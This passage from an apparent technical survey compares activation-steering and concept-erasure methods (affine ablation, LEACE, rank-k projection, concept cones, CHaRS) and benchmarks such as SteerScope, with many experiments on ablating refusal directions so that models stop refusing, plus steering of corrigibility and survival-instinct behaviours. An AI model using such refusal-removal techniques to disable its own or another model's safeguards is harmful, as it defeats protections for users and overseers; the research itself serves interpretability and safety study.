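Plain ablation moves both groups to a level that is typical of neither. Subtraction moves text with the concept to the right level on average, but pushes text without the concept down to 1. Affine ablation moves both groups to 5. It still moves individual texts without the concept, but only slightly. For example, texts at 4 and 6 both end up at 5.

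Zero can even be the typical value for texts that express the concept. If the average component along the direction were −4 for texts without the concept and 0 for texts with it, ablating to zero would give every text the value typical of the concept and might make the model express it more.

Researchers who disable whole components of a network, such as attention heads, face the same problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a component's output and lists several replacements. Mean ablation uses the component's average output, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) covers a version that searches for the constant that gives the model the lowest loss. According to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), zeroing an attention head removes both its average output and the variation around that average,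 while mean ablation removes only the variation. A model may therefore fail after zeroing because later layers needed the average output, even if they did not use the information in the variation.

Choosing between zero and the average as the reference level matters little when the average is already near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) disabled the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical rules, either by zeroing them or by setting them to an average value. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations were tiny, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages often differed clearly from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

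In experiments with image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average activations. This may be because many units in such networks output exactly zero when their feature is missing. The residual stream has no such default value, so an experimenter has to measure the reference level.

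### Deriving affine concept editing

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose derived affine concept editing (ACE) in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the mean activations with and without the concept, and let r = r⁺ − r⁻ be the mean difference, written μ in earlier sections. Let proj_r(h) = r̂(r̂ᵀh) be the part of h along r. For any reference point h₀, an activation can be split into

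h = h₀ + [(h − h₀) − proj_r(h − h₀)] + a r, where a = rᵀ(h − h₀)/‖r‖².

The bracket is the part of h − h₀ perpendicular to r, and a measures how much of the concept h contains relative to h₀. This makes a an affine function of h, with a linear term and a constant term. Plain ablation assumes the constant is zero, so that a = 0 when h = 0.

Replacing a with a chosen value α, and leaving everything else alone, gives

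h' = h − proj_r(h) + proj_r(h₀) + αr.

Marshall and colleagues fix the reference point with two requirements. At α = 0, the edited activations should have the same average as the examples without the concept, so proj_r(h₀) must equal proj_r(r⁻). At α = 1, they should have the same average as the examples with the concept, so r must be the full mean difference and not a rescaled copy. The result is

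h' = h − proj_r(h) + proj_r(r⁻) + αr.

In the example, every activation ends up with a component of 5 + 4α, whatever its component was before. Affine ablation is the case α = 0.

Addition and plain ablation each use some of these terms.

| Method | Formula | New component, if the old one was 5 | New component, if the old one was 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αr | 5 + 4α | 9 + 4α |
| Plain ablation | h − proj_r(h) | 0 | 0 |
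| Plain ablation, then addition | h − proj_r(h) + αr | 4α | 4α |
| ACE | h − proj_r(h) + proj_r(r⁻) + αr | 5 + 4α | 5 + 4α |

Plain ablation followed by addition does not give the same control as ACE. At α = 1, it sets the component to 4, which is below the average for text without the concept. Here α measures distance from zero, so its meaning depends on where a particular model's activations lie.

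### Standardised steering

Marshall and colleagues call a steering method standardised if its parameter determines how strongly the model shows the behaviour, whatever the prompt, with 1 producing the behaviour and 0 producing its absence. Addition does not meet this definition, because two prompts whose activations start 4 apart along r̂ stay 4 apart at every coefficient. Plain ablation comes closer, but it can set the component along r̂ only to zero.

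ACE fixes the component at the layer where it operates. The behaviour may still vary, depending on how the rest of the model uses that component, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

They tested this on refusal in ten open models, including Llama 3 70B. They intervened at one layer near the middle of each model and used another language model to judge whether each answer was a refusal. If ACE were perfectly standardised, harmful and harmless prompts would have the same refusal rate at every value of α.

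In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the two rates nearly matched at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5 but were further apart at 0 and 1. In the numerical example, the better settings correspond to components of 3 and 11, so control required going beyond the averages of 5 and 9. ACE gives every prompt the same component at the edited layer, so the remaining difference between prompts must come from other directions. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their vectors may be flawed or that the projection does not fully erase the concept. Pushing the component further may outweigh whatever remains.

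ACE also gave better standardisation than addition on the other models, even where no method fully controlled refusal. But Marshall and colleagues chose each layer by looking at the steered outputs, so the results reflect some manual tuning. They measured refusal but not the models' other abilities, which the SteeringSafety benchmark later tested.

The clearest evidence for the correction comes from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. Plain ablation made its output incoherent, whereas ACE with α = 0 left it coherent. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that plain ablation changed them too much in this model but not in Llama 2, as one would expect if the component were far from zero on ordinary text in the RWKV model. However, this evidence comes from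 a single model, and they illustrate the failure with an example instead of counting how often it happened.

### When plain and affine ablation coincide

At α = 0, the affine formula equals the plain one plus proj_r(r⁻), a vector that is the same for every activation. The two methods give identical results if r⁻ is at right angles to r, meaning that activations without the concept have an average component of zero along r. They give nearly the same results if that average is small compared with the length of r. This seems to have been roughly true of the refusal directions that Arditi and colleagues ablated.

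Ablating to a reference level differs from ablating to zero only by a constant shift, which cannot change the difference between two class means. Both methods therefore erase the same linear information at the edited layer. The shift helps because it gives later layers values they can handle.

Before steering, an experimenter can compare r̂ᵀr⁻ with ‖r‖ to check whether the correction is needed. The result may differ between layers, so ablating at many layers could require a separate reference level for each. The choice of reference examples also matters. For mean ablation of attention heads, *Thinking Sparks!* recommends reference data that match the test prompts in token position and template, because an average over unrelated text can be an unusual value for those prompts.

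The correction also has drawbacks. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found that last-layer activations lie far from zero. But in some models, an affine offset at that layer changed many more ordinary answers than adjusting the direction did.

### LEACE: the smallest edit that erases a concept

Affine ablation removes all variation along r, including variation unrelated to the concept. Erasing the concept linearly requires only that the class means become equal, so individual activations can be edited in more than one way. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average.

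Let h̄ be the mean of all activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which is assumed to have an inverse. Consider edits that subtract some multiple of r:

h' = h − r wᵀ(h − h̄).

The vector w determines how much to subtract from each activation. After the edit, the difference between the class means is r − r(wᵀr), which is zero if wᵀr = 1. The average squared change is ‖r‖² wᵀΣw. Minimising wᵀΣw under the constraint wᵀr = 1 gives w = Σ⁻¹r/(rᵀΣ⁻¹r), and therefore

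h' = h − r (rᵀΣ⁻¹(h − h̄)) / (rᵀΣ⁻¹r).

*LEACE* proves that no other affine map that erases the concept has a smaller average squared change, even if it moves activations in directions other than r. The proof holds for squared distance under any inner product, including those that weight some dimensions more than others. The result therefore avoids one objection to Im and Li's theorem about the mean difference, that ordinary squared distance may weight the dimensions wrongly.

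Orthogonal projection around the same reference point is

h' = h − r (rᵀ(h − h̄)) / (rᵀr).

Both formulas move each activation along r, but they calculate the distance differently. Orthogonal projection uses only the component along r. LEACE also uses features correlated with that component, which help predict how much of it is unrelated to the concept. The two give the same result if r is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning the mean difference lies along a principal component of the pooled activations. The equal-variance condition in *MidSteer* is a special case, because every direction is then an eigenvector.

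An appendix to *LEACE* has an example with four points, which the next table applies to weddings. The first coordinate is 1 for formal text and −1 for informal text. The second coordinate equals the first plus 1 if the text is about weddings, and the first minus 1 if it is about something else.

| Text | Original | Orthogonal projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, wedding | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
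| Informal, wedding | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Formal, other | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Informal, other | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The mean difference lies along the second coordinate. Orthogonal projection sets this coordinate to zero, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE sets it equal to the first coordinate, for an average of 1. Both methods make wedding texts indistinguishable from the others, but only LEACE keeps the effect of formality on the second coordinate. LEACE moves all four points a little, while orthogonal projection moves two of them further and leaves the other two in place.

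LEACE uses one formula for every activation because it has no access to the label when the model runs. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that if an experimenter knew which activations contained the concept and edited only those, the affine edit with the smallest squared change would instead be a constant shift by the mean difference. In the earlier example, this would subtract 4 from the texts that average 9 and leave the others unchanged. Using it on new text requires a reliable way to detect the concept.

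### What LEACE gains in practice

*LEACE* used the method to erase gender from the language model BERT's representations of short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The paper also compared LEACE with an orthogonal method called SAL, which for a two-class concept is the same as projecting out the mean difference. In the part-of-speech experiment, SAL led to a higher loss than LEACE in all seven language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss was 3.24 bits per byte with SAL and 1.73 with LEACE. Predicting tokens from their overall frequencies, without context, would give a lower loss than SAL, at 2.90 bits per byte. Because SAL also projects to zero instead of to the mean, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the reference level and how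 much from LEACE's use of correlated features.

Later layers can still recover information that a more careful projection has erased. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to remove a measure of spatial extent from the output of a model's first block. After the next attention step, a linear predictor could estimate that measure almost as well as if nothing had been erased.

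For steering refusal, Marshall and colleagues found that LEACE did not improve standardisation and often made it worse, though they describe these experiments as preliminary and give no figures. The four-point example shows one possible reason. After LEACE, formal texts have a component of 1 along the mean difference and informal ones have −1, so the component still depends on the prompt. This doesn't matter when the aim is to hide a label from a classifier, but standardised steering needs the component to be the same for every prompt. ACE makes it the same but requires a larger edit.

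Estimation error is another possibility. A model with 4,096-dimensional activations has a covariance matrix with more than 8 million distinct entries, and a few hundred examples cannot determine its inverse. *MidSteer* used 50,000 samples to estimate the covariance matrix but only 1,000 to estimate the relationship between the activations and each concept. Estimating a mean difference usually takes far fewer samples than estimating a covariance matrix.

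*MidSteer* also reports results that favour LEACE, but for replacing a concept rather than erasing it. The simplest replacement subtracts twice the projection, which reverses the sign of the component. If the two groups' average components are 5 and 9, they become −5 and −9, far from either original average. A version based on LEACE reflects activations around the overall mean, which is 7 if the groups are equally large, so the averages swap places as intended.

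One test aimed to make Llama 2 7B Chat less toxic and more helpful. At the strongest setting, which subtracts five times the projection, the simple method lowered the score for preserving unrelated concepts, such as mathematics and politeness, from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10, while the LEACE version left it almost unchanged at 8.47. The toxicity score, originally 0.371, rose to 0.380 under the simple method and fell to 0.346 under the LEACE version. As in the comparison with SAL, the methods differ in both the reference level and the use of the covariance matrix. Also testing an orthogonal reflection around the mean would separate the two effects.

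## Concepts that span more than one direction

The methods described so far give each concept one direction. But a concept can appear in text in several ways, and each may shift the activations differently. This would explain why Braun found steering least reliable for behaviours whose pair differences pointed in different directions.

### What each method does with two varieties

Suppose that wedding texts describe either ceremonies, which have activations at (4, 0), or receptions, which have activations at (0, 4). Other texts have an average activation of (0, 0). If ceremonies and receptions are equally common, the mean difference is (2, 2). Adding it to an activation at (0, 0) gives (2, 2), which is as far from ceremonies and from receptions as it is from (0, 0).

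Ablating this direction moves ceremonies to (2, −2) and receptions to (−2, 2). Their average is zero, so no linear classifier can separate weddings as a whole from other texts. But each vector keeps 71% of its original length, and a classifier trained to find only ceremonies would still work.

If one variety is more common, it dominates the direction. The table shows how much of each variety remains after ablation. The principal component comes from uncentred differences between wedding texts and other texts, with no other source of variation.

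| Share of ceremonies | Direction ablated | Length left, ceremonies (originally 4) | Length left, receptions (originally 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Mean difference, along (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 75% | Mean difference, along (3, 1) | 1.26 | 3.79 |
| 75% | First principal component, along (1, 0) | 0 | 4 |

When 75% of the wedding texts are about ceremonies, the first principal component misses receptions entirely. The second component lies along (0, 1) and captures receptions, so the two components together span the concept. When the shares are equal, the variances tie and uncentred PCA could return any direction in the plane. Centred PCA would return the line through (1, −1), which separates ceremonies from receptions. Adding that direction would not make a text more about weddings, but it and the mean difference together also span the concept.

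### Projecting out several directions

To remove both varieties, an experimenter can project out several directions at once. Let U be a matrix whose k columns are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Written with U, the earlier formula for removing several perpendicular directions becomes the rank-k projection

h' = h − UUᵀh.

Uᵀh lists the k components of h along the columns of U, and multiplying by U turns them back into the vector to subtract. In the wedding example, using (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the columns moves both varieties to (0, 0), the average for other texts. If that average were some other point m, the affine version h' = h − UUᵀ(h − m) would move them to m.

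In general, a concept with k varieties has k mean differences, one between each variety and the texts without the concept. Projecting out all of them makes every class mean equal, so a linear classifier can no longer identify any of the varieties.

The mean differences for different varieties are rarely at right angles, and removing them one after another doesn't give the same result as removing them together. Take h = (1, 1) and the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first gives (0, 1). This has a component of 0.8 along the second direction, so the next step subtracts (0.48, 0.64) and gives

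h' = (−0.48, 0.36).

The second removal puts −0.48 back along the first direction. Removing the directions in the opposite order gives (0, −0.12). The rank-2 projection gives (0, 0) because the two directions span the whole plane.

Alternating between the two removals eventually gives the same result. Each further step multiplies the remaining length by 0.6, the cosine similarity between the directions. If the cosine were 0.9, ten further steps would still leave 35% of that length.

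The usual solution is to make the directions perpendicular first, using the Gram–Schmidt procedure. This procedure keeps (1, 0), subtracts from (0.6, 0.8) the part along (1, 0), and rescales the remainder, (0, 0.8), to (0, 1).

Gram–Schmidt can also turn noise into a direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed mean-difference directions for several kinds of refusal, then recomputed each from other samples of the same kind. The recomputed directions typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.98. If an experimenter treated two of them as separate directions, subtracting the second's component along the first would leave only about 20% of its length. Gram–Schmidt would scale this remainder up fivefold to unit length, and the projection would then remove a dimension that mostly reflects the choice of examples.

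### What each extra dimension removes

A rank-k projection moves activations by an average squared distance of

E‖UUᵀh‖² = Σⱼ (mⱼ² + sⱼ²),

where mⱼ and sⱼ² are the mean and variance of the component along column j. Every extra column adds a term that can't be negative. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions holds on average only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing a few of these does little harm. But directions computed from data often lie where activations vary a lot, and other concepts may use them too. Removing them can do much more harm, as in the part-of-speech experiment in *LEACE*.

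Principal components of pooled activations are especially risky, because the top k components contain more variance than any other k perpendicular directions. Once they cover the varieties of the concept, the next component will probably capture something else that varies widely, such as topic or format. This argument is geometric, and how much each dimension harms the model's behaviour has to be measured and may differ between concepts.

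Even a single direction can contain content unrelated to the concept. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent to search for refusal directions, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts. Ablating these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less than ablating the mean difference did, on average over seven models. Part of the mean difference was therefore not needed for its effect on refusal. Projecting out several mean differences could remove unnecessary content with each one.

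### Concept cones

Refusal is the main test of whether one direction is enough, because Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction had a strong effect on it in 13 models. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for whole regions of directions with the same effect. They define a concept cone as all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

where b₁, …, b_N are perpendicular unit vectors. Every direction in the cone should increase refusal when added and reduce it when ablated. The coefficients cannot be negative because −bᵢ would have the opposite effect when added.

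They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect, especially in smaller models. They suggest that larger models have room for more separate directions because their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

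A cone alone does not rule out a single underlying direction. Suppose that later layers produce a refusal whenever the component along one direction r̂ exceeds a threshold, and that h = a r̂. Ablating a direction b at an angle θ to r̂ reduces this component from a to

a − a cos²θ = a sin²θ.

If r̂ lies in the middle of an N-dimensional cone, cos²θ is 1/N for each edge bᵢ, so ablating an edge removes half of the component along r̂ if N = 2 and a fifth if N = 5. Ablating any direction in the cone would then stop refusals that were close enough to the threshold, even though the model uses only r̂. On this account, the effect should also weaken as N grows, most of all at the edges. Wollschläger and colleagues report that the edges do tend to fail first.

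They therefore used a stricter test. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the mean difference, ablated each of the two in turn, and measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. Perpendicular directions are guaranteed to be independent only at the point where one is projected out, because later layers can mix them.

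They call two directions representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. With this condition added to the search, they found several directions that each reduced refusal more than random ones did, although those found later had weaker effects. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, ablating more of these directions together reduced refusal further, with diminishing returns.

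This is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are. But it is also consistent with several independent signals contributing to one decision, since removing more of them would lower their total further. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised all their directions towards the same target outputs, and they acknowledge that this may have made fully distinct mechanisms harder to find.

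### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, which included harmful requests, requests for professional advice, requests beyond a model's abilities and requests too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between pairs of directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and averaged 0.55. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for impossible or unclear requests.

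Much of the average similarity of 0.55 could come from the way the directions were computed, rather than from a large shared component. Ten of the 11 sets drew their harmless examples from the same pool. Suppose the means of two sets and of the harmless pool lie at equal distances from a common centre, in perpendicular directions. The two sets then have nothing in common, but their mean differences have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5 because both subtract the same harmless mean. The ten sets that share a pool have an average cosine similarity of 0.59 with one another, but only 0.38 with the remaining set, which has its own harmless examples.

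Interventions give more direct evidence. At high strength, adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse almost every prompt, harmful or harmless. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. The similar results at high strength are partly a ceiling effect, since at a moderate strength Gemma refused 38% to 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction.

The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. In Gemma, the direction derived from requests beyond the model's abilities produced refusals that mentioned a lack of ability, while most of the safety directions produced refusals that mentioned harm or ethics. The pattern was less clear in Llama 3 8B.

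Ablating one direction computed from safety prompts reduced Gemma's refusals from 100% to between 34% and 45% in the four sets of impossible or unclear requests, and to 15% or less in the other seven sets. The direction therefore contributes to refusals in all eleven sets, but other directions must support many of the refusals of impossible or unclear requests.

This remainder is only weak evidence against Arditi and colleagues, whose claim was about refusing harmful requests. It is often sensible for a model to ask for missing information or say it can't see an image, but Joad and colleagues count such answers as non-compliance. Their automatic classifier also labelled some requests for clarification as refusals. Their result shows that one direction does not cover this broader category.

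They also tested a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets. In their summary, they report that ablating it overturned 70–87% of refusals in three models, but the averages in their detailed results are only 35–46% over five random samples. The figures in the summary match those for directions built in other ways. The evidence for a large shared component is therefore weaker than it appears from the summary.

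Joad and colleagues make a further argument using sparse autoencoders. For each set, they ranked 16,384 autoencoder features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. This overlap could reflect a common core. But only about 91 features are active at a time at layer 20, so many of the 1,000 features in each list may hardly distinguish the two groups, and ties among them could inflate the overlap.

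### Two components in Gemma 2 9B

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compare a Gemma model's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals of questions about its own hidden instructions. For each kind, they trained a linear classifier to separate the prompts from neutral questions. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Cosine similarity to the mean difference between harmful and neutral prompts was 0.68 for the harmful-request direction and 0.24 for the hidden-instructions direction.

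Khindkar and Povarova interpret the mean difference as a mixture of separate components. The geometry is weak evidence for this, because they fitted each classifier to only 10 prompts per category, and many other directions would separate those prompts equally well. They acknowledge this and rely on interventions for their causal claims.

One intervention added the harmful-request mean difference while the model answered questions about its instructions. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 for random vectors of the same size. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, so the vector mainly changed how it refused. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. Each test used only 10 prompts, and the word list included common refusal phrases as well as words about harm.

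They also disabled the 250 autoencoder features most associated with each kind of prompt. Disabling the features for harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about instructions at 100%. Disabling the features for questions about instructions reduced refusals of those questions to 35% and refusals of harmful requests to 95%. When asked about its instructions, the model mostly moved from explicit refusals to evasive answers, not to full disclosure. These results support separate components, but they don't test a rank-2 projection, because the intervention removes features instead of projecting out directions.

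Both sides can accept that one direction strongly affects whether a model refuses harmful requests, and that other directions carry information about the kind of request and the wording of the refusal. They disagree about whether these directions all influence a single decision to refuse or act through separate mechanisms. Adding the vectors at high strength can't settle this, because at that strength they all push the model towards refusing everything.

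### Vectors that depend on the input

Another approach uses a different vector for each activation. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) divides the activations from each class into clusters and calculates the shifts between them. This method, CHaRS, does not need contrastive pairs.

Let aᵢ be the centres of the clusters in the starting class and bⱼ those in the target class. Each possible shift is vᵢⱼ = bⱼ − aᵢ. Abdullaev and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions at the lowest total cost, to give each shift a weight Pᵢⱼ. The cost is the squared distance between the two centres, so nearby clusters tend to match. The vector for an activation h is then

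v(h) = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ k(h, aᵢ) vᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ k(h, aᵢ),

where k(h, aᵢ) is larger when h is closer to aᵢ. Activation addition becomes h' = h + αv(h). With one cluster in each class, v(h) is the ordinary mean difference.

For example, suppose news reports lie at (0, 0) and recipes at (10, 0), while wedding reports lie at (0, 4) and wedding menus at (14, 0). If all four groups are equally large, the mean difference is (2, 2), which suits neither kind of text. The matching that moves the groups least overall pairs news with wedding reports and recipes with wedding menus. CHaRS therefore shifts a typical news report by about (0, 4) and a typical recipe by about (4, 0).

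The result depends on how the clusters are matched. If every starting cluster were matched equally with every target cluster, news reports would move by about (7, 2), to a point between wedding reports and menus where no text lies. In a test on Qwen2.5 7B with five clusters, equal matching had a success rate of 42%, compared with 95% for optimal transport and 91% for a single mean difference.

A variant of CHaRS combines the mean difference with PCA. The weighted average of all the shifts equals the mean difference, and centred PCA finds how the individual shifts vary around it. The variant starts from the mean difference and adds only the largest components, in amounts that depend on h. Centring, which can remove the concept from PCA of paired differences, is useful here because the mean difference already supplies the part that the shifts share.

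For ablation, Abdullaev and colleagues rescale v(h) to length one and project it out of h. This removes only one direction from each activation, and that direction can differ between activations, whereas a rank-k projection removes every variety's direction from every text. However, the map is no longer linear, so the proof that projecting out a mean difference erases linear information does not apply.

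CHaRS overrode refusal more often than a single mean difference did. With addition, its success rate was 1.0 to 6.7 percentage points higher in seven models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. With ablation, it was 1.0 to 4.8 points higher in the six of these models with up to 14 billion parameters. The test set had only about 104 prompts, so the gains amount to one to seven prompts.

The gains are small but consistent across models. Some of the improvement may come from tuning the number of clusters, which had no steady relationship with success. For at least two models, the main result equals the best score in a search over cluster numbers, while a single mean difference has no comparable setting to tune.

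Abdullaev and colleagues also used CHaRS to reduce toxic text. In Llama 3 8B, it cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% without steering to 1.2%. Linear-AcT, an earlier method that fits an affine map between the two classes, cut it to 1.9%. However, CHaRS worsened the model's prediction of ordinary text somewhat more than Linear-AcT did. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 9.17 to 9.85 with CHaRS and to 9.32 with Linear-AcT.

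## Mean difference and PCA compared under the same intervention

Comparing mean difference with PCA fairly requires computing both directions from the same examples and applying them in the same way. A few studies come close to this. Most of them add the vector at a single layer, and in these the mean difference works better. The size of its advantage depends on which vectors the experimenters put into PCA and how strongly they added the resulting direction.

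### Multiple-choice questions in Llama 2

Im and Li ran the most direct comparison. They computed vectors for seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat from the same answer-letter pairs and applied them all at layer 13. For each method, they chose the multiplier that did best on a validation set, then tested it on new questions, once adding the vector and once subtracting it.

The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model chose the answer that matched the behaviour. In each cell, the first figure is for addition (higher is better) and the second is for subtraction (lower is better). One-boxing is one of the two choices in Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle about a reliable predictor.

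| Behaviour | Mean difference | PCA of paired differences | PCA of pooled activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 / 10 | 48 / 18 | 48 / 34 |
| Corrigibility | 90 / 16 | 68 / 48 | 62 / 62 |
| One-boxing | 64 / 24 | 48 / 40 | 50 / 40 |
| Refusal | 90 / 20 | 64 / 64 | 66 / 64 |
| Self-awareness | 80 / 12 | 32 / 36 | 32 / 36 |
| Survival instinct | 64 / 18 | 58 / 30 | 58 / 28 |
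| Wealth-seeking | 62 / 28 | 56 / 48 | 56 / 48 |

The mean difference did best for every behaviour, both when added and when subtracted. Without figures for the unsteered model, the gap between addition and subtraction is the clearest measure of control. Over the seven behaviours, this gap averaged 57 percentage points for the mean difference, 13 for PCA of differences and 9 for PCA of pooled activations. PCA of differences gave no control over refusal, and both kinds of PCA moved the model slightly the wrong way on self-awareness.

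Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. All the accuracies are even percentages, as they would be with 50 test questions per behaviour. If so, the lead of 62% to 56% on wealth-seeking amounts to three questions. That lead seems less likely to be due to chance when subtraction is included, because subtracting the vectors gave accuracies of 28% and 48%.

On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the matching answer, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 points. Adding the direction from PCA of differences lowered it for five behaviours, by 1 to 19 points.

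The 44-point drop for corrigibility is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which the matching answer had an average probability of 86% over all questions. Both results can be true only if the unsteered model preferred the corrigible answer on less than a third of the questions. But with PCA vectors, which seem to have had little effect, the model chose that answer on 48–68% of them. A larger multiplier in the test on these questions might explain the conflict.

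### Unequal lengths and centring

Im and Li controlled for the layer and the place in the network, but not for vector length, since only the principal components had a maximum length of 3. If the class means were 9 apart, a principal component pointing in exactly the right direction could cover at most a third of that distance, whereas the mean difference would cover all of it with a multiplier of 1.

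Results for a third kind of vector suggest that length affected how well the vectors steered. Im and Li trained a linear classifier to separate the two classes and used its weights as a steering vector. In their plot for corrigibility, this vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter, and they attribute its weaker effect to its length. The gap between adding and subtracting it was 48 points, compared with 74 for the mean difference.

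But length can't fully explain PCA's results. For corrigibility, the PCA directions were nearly perpendicular to the separation between the classes, so making them longer would not have helped much. Vectors of length 3 or less were also long enough in this model to move accuracy on survival instinct by about 30 points.

Centring may have added to the problem. Im and Li's argument against PCA of differences assumes that the calculation subtracts the mean. If Im and Li also subtracted it in their experiments, they removed the concept from the data before looking for it. The two kinds of PCA also gave suspiciously similar results. When Im and Li added the vectors, the average probability of the matching answer differed between the two methods by less than half a point on all seven behaviours. Both methods may have found the same irrelevant direction, such as the one for the answer letter, or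 both vectors may have been too weak to affect most behaviours. Repeating the experiment with uncentred differences and vectors of equal length would take little compute and settle much of this.

Im and Li also tested the methods on free-text answers, using a multiplier of 1 or −1 to add or subtract each vector. GPT-4 rated each answer from 0 to 10 for the behaviour. On all seven behaviours, the mean difference produced a larger gap in ratings between adding and subtracting than either kind of PCA. The classifier produced a larger gap than the mean difference on three. On corrigibility, its gap was 7.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the mean difference, even though the mean difference is the best vector to add in terms of squared distance (Theorem 3.1).

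These gaps can mislead on their own. For refusal, the mean-difference vector scored 10 when added and 9.6 when subtracted, while both kinds of PCA scored about 4.5 either way. So the mean-difference vector changed the answers greatly, but subtracting it did not reduce refusal.

### SteerScope

A larger study, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), presents SteerScope, a benchmark of 23 methods on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. It judges success on free text and also measures damage, partly with multiple-choice tests. SteerScope builds on *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts but measured side effects only on fluency and instruction following. SteerScope generates data and judges answers the same way but adds many more tests of side effects.

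For each concept, a language model wrote 72 pairs of answers to the same instructions, one answer with the concept and one without. Yang and colleagues computed directions from these data using the mean difference, PCA on only the answers with the concept, and LAT, then added each direction at layer 20. As a control, they also computed a mean difference with randomly assigned labels.

A second language model, GPT-4o mini, scored each steered answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: how clearly it expressed the concept (C), how relevant it was to the instruction (I), and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

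O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

with O = 0 if any of the three is zero. An answer that expresses the concept perfectly but ignores the question therefore scores nothing. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

Yang and colleagues tested each method at the steering strength with the best average overall score, using English instructions and their translations into Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows changes from the unsteered model for 50 concepts, with English before the slash and the average of the other languages after it. "Prompting" means placing an instruction about the concept, written by a language model, before the user's text.

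| Model and method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, mean difference | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.10 |
| 2B, PCA | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.49 | 0.08 / 0.03 |
| 2B, LAT | 0.24 / 0.29 | 0.32 / 0.54 | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.05 / 0.02 |
| 2B, random labels | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.04 | −0.01 / 0.01 |
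| 2B, prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| 9B, mean difference | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.30 |
| 9B, PCA | 0.12 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.39 | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.10 / 0.14 |
| 9B, LAT | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| 9B, random labels | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.03 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 1.03 / 0.98 |

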